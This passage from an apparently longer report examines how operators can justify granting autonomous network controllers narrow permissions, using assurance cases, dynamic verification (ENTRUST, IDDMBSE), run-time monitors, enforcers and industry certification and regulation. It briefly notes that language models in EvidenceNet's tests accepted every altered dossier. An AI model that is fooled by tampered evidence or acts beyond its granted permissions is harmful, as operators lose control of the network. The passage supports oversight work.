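The bound is only as reliable as the claims behind its numbers. Engineers in industries such as nuclear energy, medical devices and air traffic control set out such claims in an assurance case. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017) cites a defence standard that defines an assurance case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

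Many engineers draw these arguments in the Goal Structuring Notation. A *goal* is a claim, a *strategy* explains how the author divides a goal into smaller claims, and a *solution* is a piece of evidence. The diagram also records context, assumptions and justifications, and the author can mark a claim as *undeveloped* if its support is still missing.

Calinescu and colleagues give the example of software for a heating system. The main claim, that the system is safe at all times, rests on three others: the control function is safe, the monitoring function is safe, and the two are independent. Simulation supports the first, testing the second, and a formal proof the third. Even if the first two claims were well supported, without the third a single fault could disable both functions, as the topology feed did at the retailer.

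The retailer could write a short case for letting its controller reroute traffic around a failing link. Routers already do this when a link goes down completely. But a damaged cable that loses one packet in ten may still carry enough protocol messages for the routers to keep using it, so the controller has to raise the link's routing metric. The main claim is that the controller can do this without approval while keeping guests away from the payment servers and the tills connected.

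| Supporting claim | Evidence | Limits of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No guest packet reaches a payment server on any route | Proof for all link costs | Covers only the addresses in the rule |
| The tills can still reach the servers | Proof for any one unusable link | Doesn't cover a second fault |
| The other route can carry the traffic | Simulation with traffic from the busiest Saturday | Next year may be busier |
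| B and C still have their filters | Monitor that reads the active filters, with 59 successful fault tests | Engineers chose the faults |
| The retailer can undo a bad change | Timer on the router, with a monthly rehearsal | Can't recover stolen data |
| The proof and the monitor don't share a source of error | Test in which engineers corrupt the topology feed | Other shared parts may remain |

The target of 50 milliseconds would appear as an undeveloped claim, because none of this evidence establishes that the new route meets it.

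Writing the case also helps the retailer define the permission. The capacity claim is one of the weaker ones because it relies on a forecast. The retailer could replace the forecast with a condition that the controller may act only if the current traffic on both routes would fill less than 80% of the remaining one. An enforcer can check this just before each change. The retailer could also allow only one change every ten minutes, because constant switching is harmful even if each change is harmless.

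None of the six claims depends on how the controller makes its decisions, so retraining it doesn't invalidate the case. Replacing C with another vendor's router would invalidate it, as would a second broken link. The case should list these events, and the permission should lapse when one occurs.

The retailer still has to decide whether to grant the permission. If a leak would cost $1 million, a bound of 1.5 in 10,000 means an expected loss of at most $150 per change. Suppose waiting 20 minutes for an engineer's approval costs $2,000 in lost sales while the cable drops packets. That is more than the approval could save, even if the engineer catches every harmful change. For a change that can wait until Monday, approval might cost only $20 of an engineer's time. If the expected loss is $150, the approval is worth paying for if the engineer would catch at least one in every seven or eight harmful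 changes.

### Evidence that the system updates itself

An autonomous network changes too often for engineers to rewrite an assurance case by hand each time. Calinescu and colleagues addressed this problem for self-adaptive software, which adjusts its own settings while it runs. Their method, ENTRUST, works in three stages:

1. Before deployment, engineers model and verify the controller. The results go into a partial assurance case, which has gaps for everything that depends on conditions during operation.
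2. When conditions change, the controller analyses the available configurations with an updated model and selects one that meets the requirements.
3. The results of this analysis fill the gaps, which completes the case for the new configuration.

The second and third stages run without human involvement. Calinescu and colleagues' version of the method uses two existing verification tools: UPPAAL, which checks models that include time, and PRISM, which calculates probabilities.

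One of the two test systems is an underwater vehicle that measures properties of the sea, such as salinity. Every ten metres, it should take at least 20 sufficiently accurate measurements and use no more than 120 joules to do so. Suppose its sensor takes five measurements a second, each measurement uses 3 joules, and 90% are accurate enough. At two metres per second, the vehicle covers ten metres in five seconds, so it collects an average of 22.5 accurate measurements for 75 joules. If the sensor slows to four measurements a second, the average falls to 18, and the old evidence no longer supports the configuration. The controller could slow the vehicle to 1.6 metres per second, which brings the average back to 22.5, provided accuracy doesn't fall at the lower speed. This calculation would become part of the assurance case.

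If the controller finds no suitable configuration within two seconds, the vehicle must stop. The other test system, which trades currencies, skips the trade in that situation. A network operator has no equally simple fallback, because the network has to keep carrying traffic while the controller searches for a configuration.

These were proof-of-concept systems, so they are evidence that the method is feasible in two different fields, but not that it prevents accidents. ENTRUST also assumes that the requirements and the controlled system are correct. In a network, the controlled system includes the routers, so this means assuming that no rule has been forgotten and that every router behaves like its model. Renewing the evidence after each change can reduce a in the bound, but not the part of s that comes from the specification.

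In networks, EvidenceNet does something similar on a smaller scale by rejecting every observation made before the latest configuration command. But it determines only whether a change has taken effect, so the operator still has to make the wider argument for granting the permission.

For robots, Baras, Damera and colleagues (2026), in *IDDMBSE*, combine more kinds of evidence. A design must pass three modules:

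- Mathematical verification proves properties of a model of the robot.
- Data-driven verification estimates failure rates from many simulated runs where a formal model would be too difficult.
- Runtime monitoring checks the deployed robot and raises an alarm if it breaks a requirement.

Baras and colleagues combine proofs, testing and monitoring because each has a gap. The models used for proofs quickly lose accuracy, testing can't show that a system has no faults, and monitoring can't improve a design in advance. To save computation, they first use simple calculations to eliminate designs that clearly fail a requirement, then simulate the rest. An operator could similarly check all proposed changes with a fast verifier and emulate only the ones that pass.

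All three modules draw on one shared system model, which makes it easy to trace a proof and a monitor to the same requirement. But this also creates a common cause of failure, because the proof, the simulation and the monitor can all give a passing result when the requirement is wrong. The demonstrations used a ground robot in a simulated test range, so they provide little evidence of how well the method would work in a network.

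### Narrow proofs and the whole system

Sifakis and colleagues also combine evidence from design and operation, but they hold that only simulation and testing can assess an autonomous system's overall trustworthiness.

Sifakis and colleagues distinguish two kinds of system. In a *technical* system, engineers can define the relation between inputs and outputs mathematically. A packet filter, for example, takes a header as input and outputs "forward" or "drop". A *non-technical* system works with data that need interpretation, such as language or images. If a shop manager types "keep the tills fast during the sale", no program can decide objectively whether an agent has understood the request. They classify autonomous systems in general as non-technical.

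Traditional safety engineering tries to list the causes of every hazard and design a remedy for each. Sifakis and colleagues consider this impractical when many agents interact in an unpredictable environment and the system can add or remove agents as it runs. Sifakis and Harel add that engineers lack adequate ways to model such a system as a whole. Both papers describe a shift towards run-time assurance, in which safeguards respond to hazards as they appear.

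Both papers still give design-time evidence a role. Sifakis and Harel recommend hybrid designs that combine learned components with components engineers can model, and Sifakis and colleagues write that a well-chosen architecture can guarantee some properties of the whole system by construction. Both papers also describe today's tests as inadequate, because engineers still have to develop definitions of success and measures of test coverage for autonomous systems. A simulation without failures is also evidence only if the simulated days resemble real ones.

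The argument is convincing for the whole network, but granting a single permission requires much less. The rule about guests concerns headers, tables and filters, so a verifier can prove it no matter who or what proposed the change. The retailer doesn't need to know whether its network is trustworthy overall before it lets the controller raise the routing metric of one link.

Sifakis and colleagues could fairly reply that two changes that are safe separately can be unsafe together, and that 50 permissions make 1,225 pairs. This isn't a serious problem for the guest rule, as long as an enforcer applies one change at a time and checks the complete result against the rule. It is a serious problem for congestion, or for controllers that keep undoing each other's changes, because operators have no comparable proof for these. Simulation and testing are the best evidence available for such problems,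 and that evidence gets weaker as the number of interacting controllers grows. An operator can therefore have good grounds for granting many narrow permissions and still lack good grounds for letting the network govern itself.

### Evidence that institutions accept

Operators often have to convince regulators and customers, as well as their own engineers, that an autonomous network can be trusted. TM Forum's Trustworthy AI Governance Certification, announced in October 2026, is the telecom industry's main new attempt to help them.

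The certification, which TM Forum developed with the consultancy Accenture, mostly examines process. It is built around what TM Forum calls the four Ps: policy, people, process and platform controls. According to TelecomTV, operators will have to provide evidence of how they implemented these controls and how well they work. The announcement quoted in TelecomTV's *What's up with… TM Forum, Etisalat, telco capex* describes the result as a measure of maturity, workforce readiness and operational accountability.

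Some of the evidence is about behaviour. Guy Lupo of TM Forum wants operators to monitor their models' performance, detect drift and set thresholds for acceptable behaviour. He is in effect asking for monitors, and neither article mentions formal proofs. The requirements may still change, since Telecompaper's *TM Forum to offer AI trust certification in partnership with Accenture* describes the certification as the future result of a multi-year collaboration.

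A TM Forum hackathon in Dallas that October came closer to testing behaviour. More than 200 developers built controls for a simulated autonomous telecom environment. The winning team, from Infosys, demonstrated software that stopped autonomous operations and passed the decision to a person when the operations exceeded set limits. The demonstration is evidence that engineers can build such an enforcer, but a certified operator won't necessarily have one.

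TM Forum's other schemes assess different things. Its Level 4 certifications rose within a year from 15 at six providers to 53 at 20, according to TelecomTV's *Asia leads the way towards the autonomous, AI-native telco* (2026). They assess how much a network does alone. "You can be at Level 4 autonomy, but not trusted," Lupo told TelecomTV. Another certification, which TM Forum (2026) was still defining with Mauritius Telecom in July, covers how operators run AI models, including security, monitoring and costs. TM Forum has come closest to asking for evidence before action in its recommendation that operators limit agents' authority and verify their actions, reported in *TM Forum calls for controls on telecoms AI agents* (Daws, 2026).

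The Next Generation Mobile Networks Alliance (NGMN), whose board includes executives from Orange, China Mobile and Vodafone, offers guidance instead of a certificate. Its *Network Automation and Autonomy Phase III* (11 August 2026) is about AI agents in mobile networks. NGMN expects these agents to help operators reach trusted Level 4 networks, but only after significant changes in architecture, standards, security, operations and governance.

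NGMN pays more attention to how a system behaves. The Greek news site Infocom lists mechanisms from its report, including policy compliance, observability, explainability, determinism and assurance. Fierce Network's *NGMN*, a news article on the report, adds that each agent needs an identity, only the permissions its task requires and a traceable history. TeleSemana's *El camino hacia las redes autónomas* (2026) explains these demands by citing NGMN's warning that operators will have to adapt and harden general-purpose agent technology before it can meet a telecom network's requirements.

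Observability requires monitoring, and Guangyi Liu of China Mobile, a member of NGMN's board, also wants shared test environments and evidence-based validation of agents' behaviour. None of the mechanisms on Infocom's list is a formal proof, although "assurance" could include one. Determinism makes a test repeatable but doesn't guarantee a correct answer. The language models in EvidenceNet's tests were perfectly consistent and still accepted every altered dossier.

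According to Infocom, Laurent Leboucher of Orange, who chairs the board, said operators will have to take controlled risks as they learn. That is reasonable for changes whose harm is small and easy to reverse, such as adjusting the angle of one antenna.

The EU AI Act, which is legally binding, classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure. In June 2026, TM Forum expected the audit and governance duties for high-risk systems to begin that August, but the EU has since postponed them to December 2027 for this category.

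The Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, test the system, keep technical documentation, and build in logging and human oversight. They must also keep monitoring the system after they sell it. Most of these requirements concern process and paperwork, but the tests and logs provide some evidence of how the system behaves. The Act does not require formal proof, though a provider could include one in its documentation. For critical infrastructure, the provider normally assesses its own compliance, so an outside examiner may never see the evidence.

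It is also unclear which network software the category covers. The 2024 text describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function. One of its examples is a fire alarm control system in a cloud computing centre. A controller that chooses routes is part of a network's normal operation, so it may fall outside this description. An enforcer that blocks dangerous commands fits better, but it may not legally count as AI if it follows fixed rules.

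In the retailer's assurance case, a governance certificate could support a claim about people and procedures, for example that someone reviews the case whenever engineers replace a router. It would not be evidence that C has its filter.
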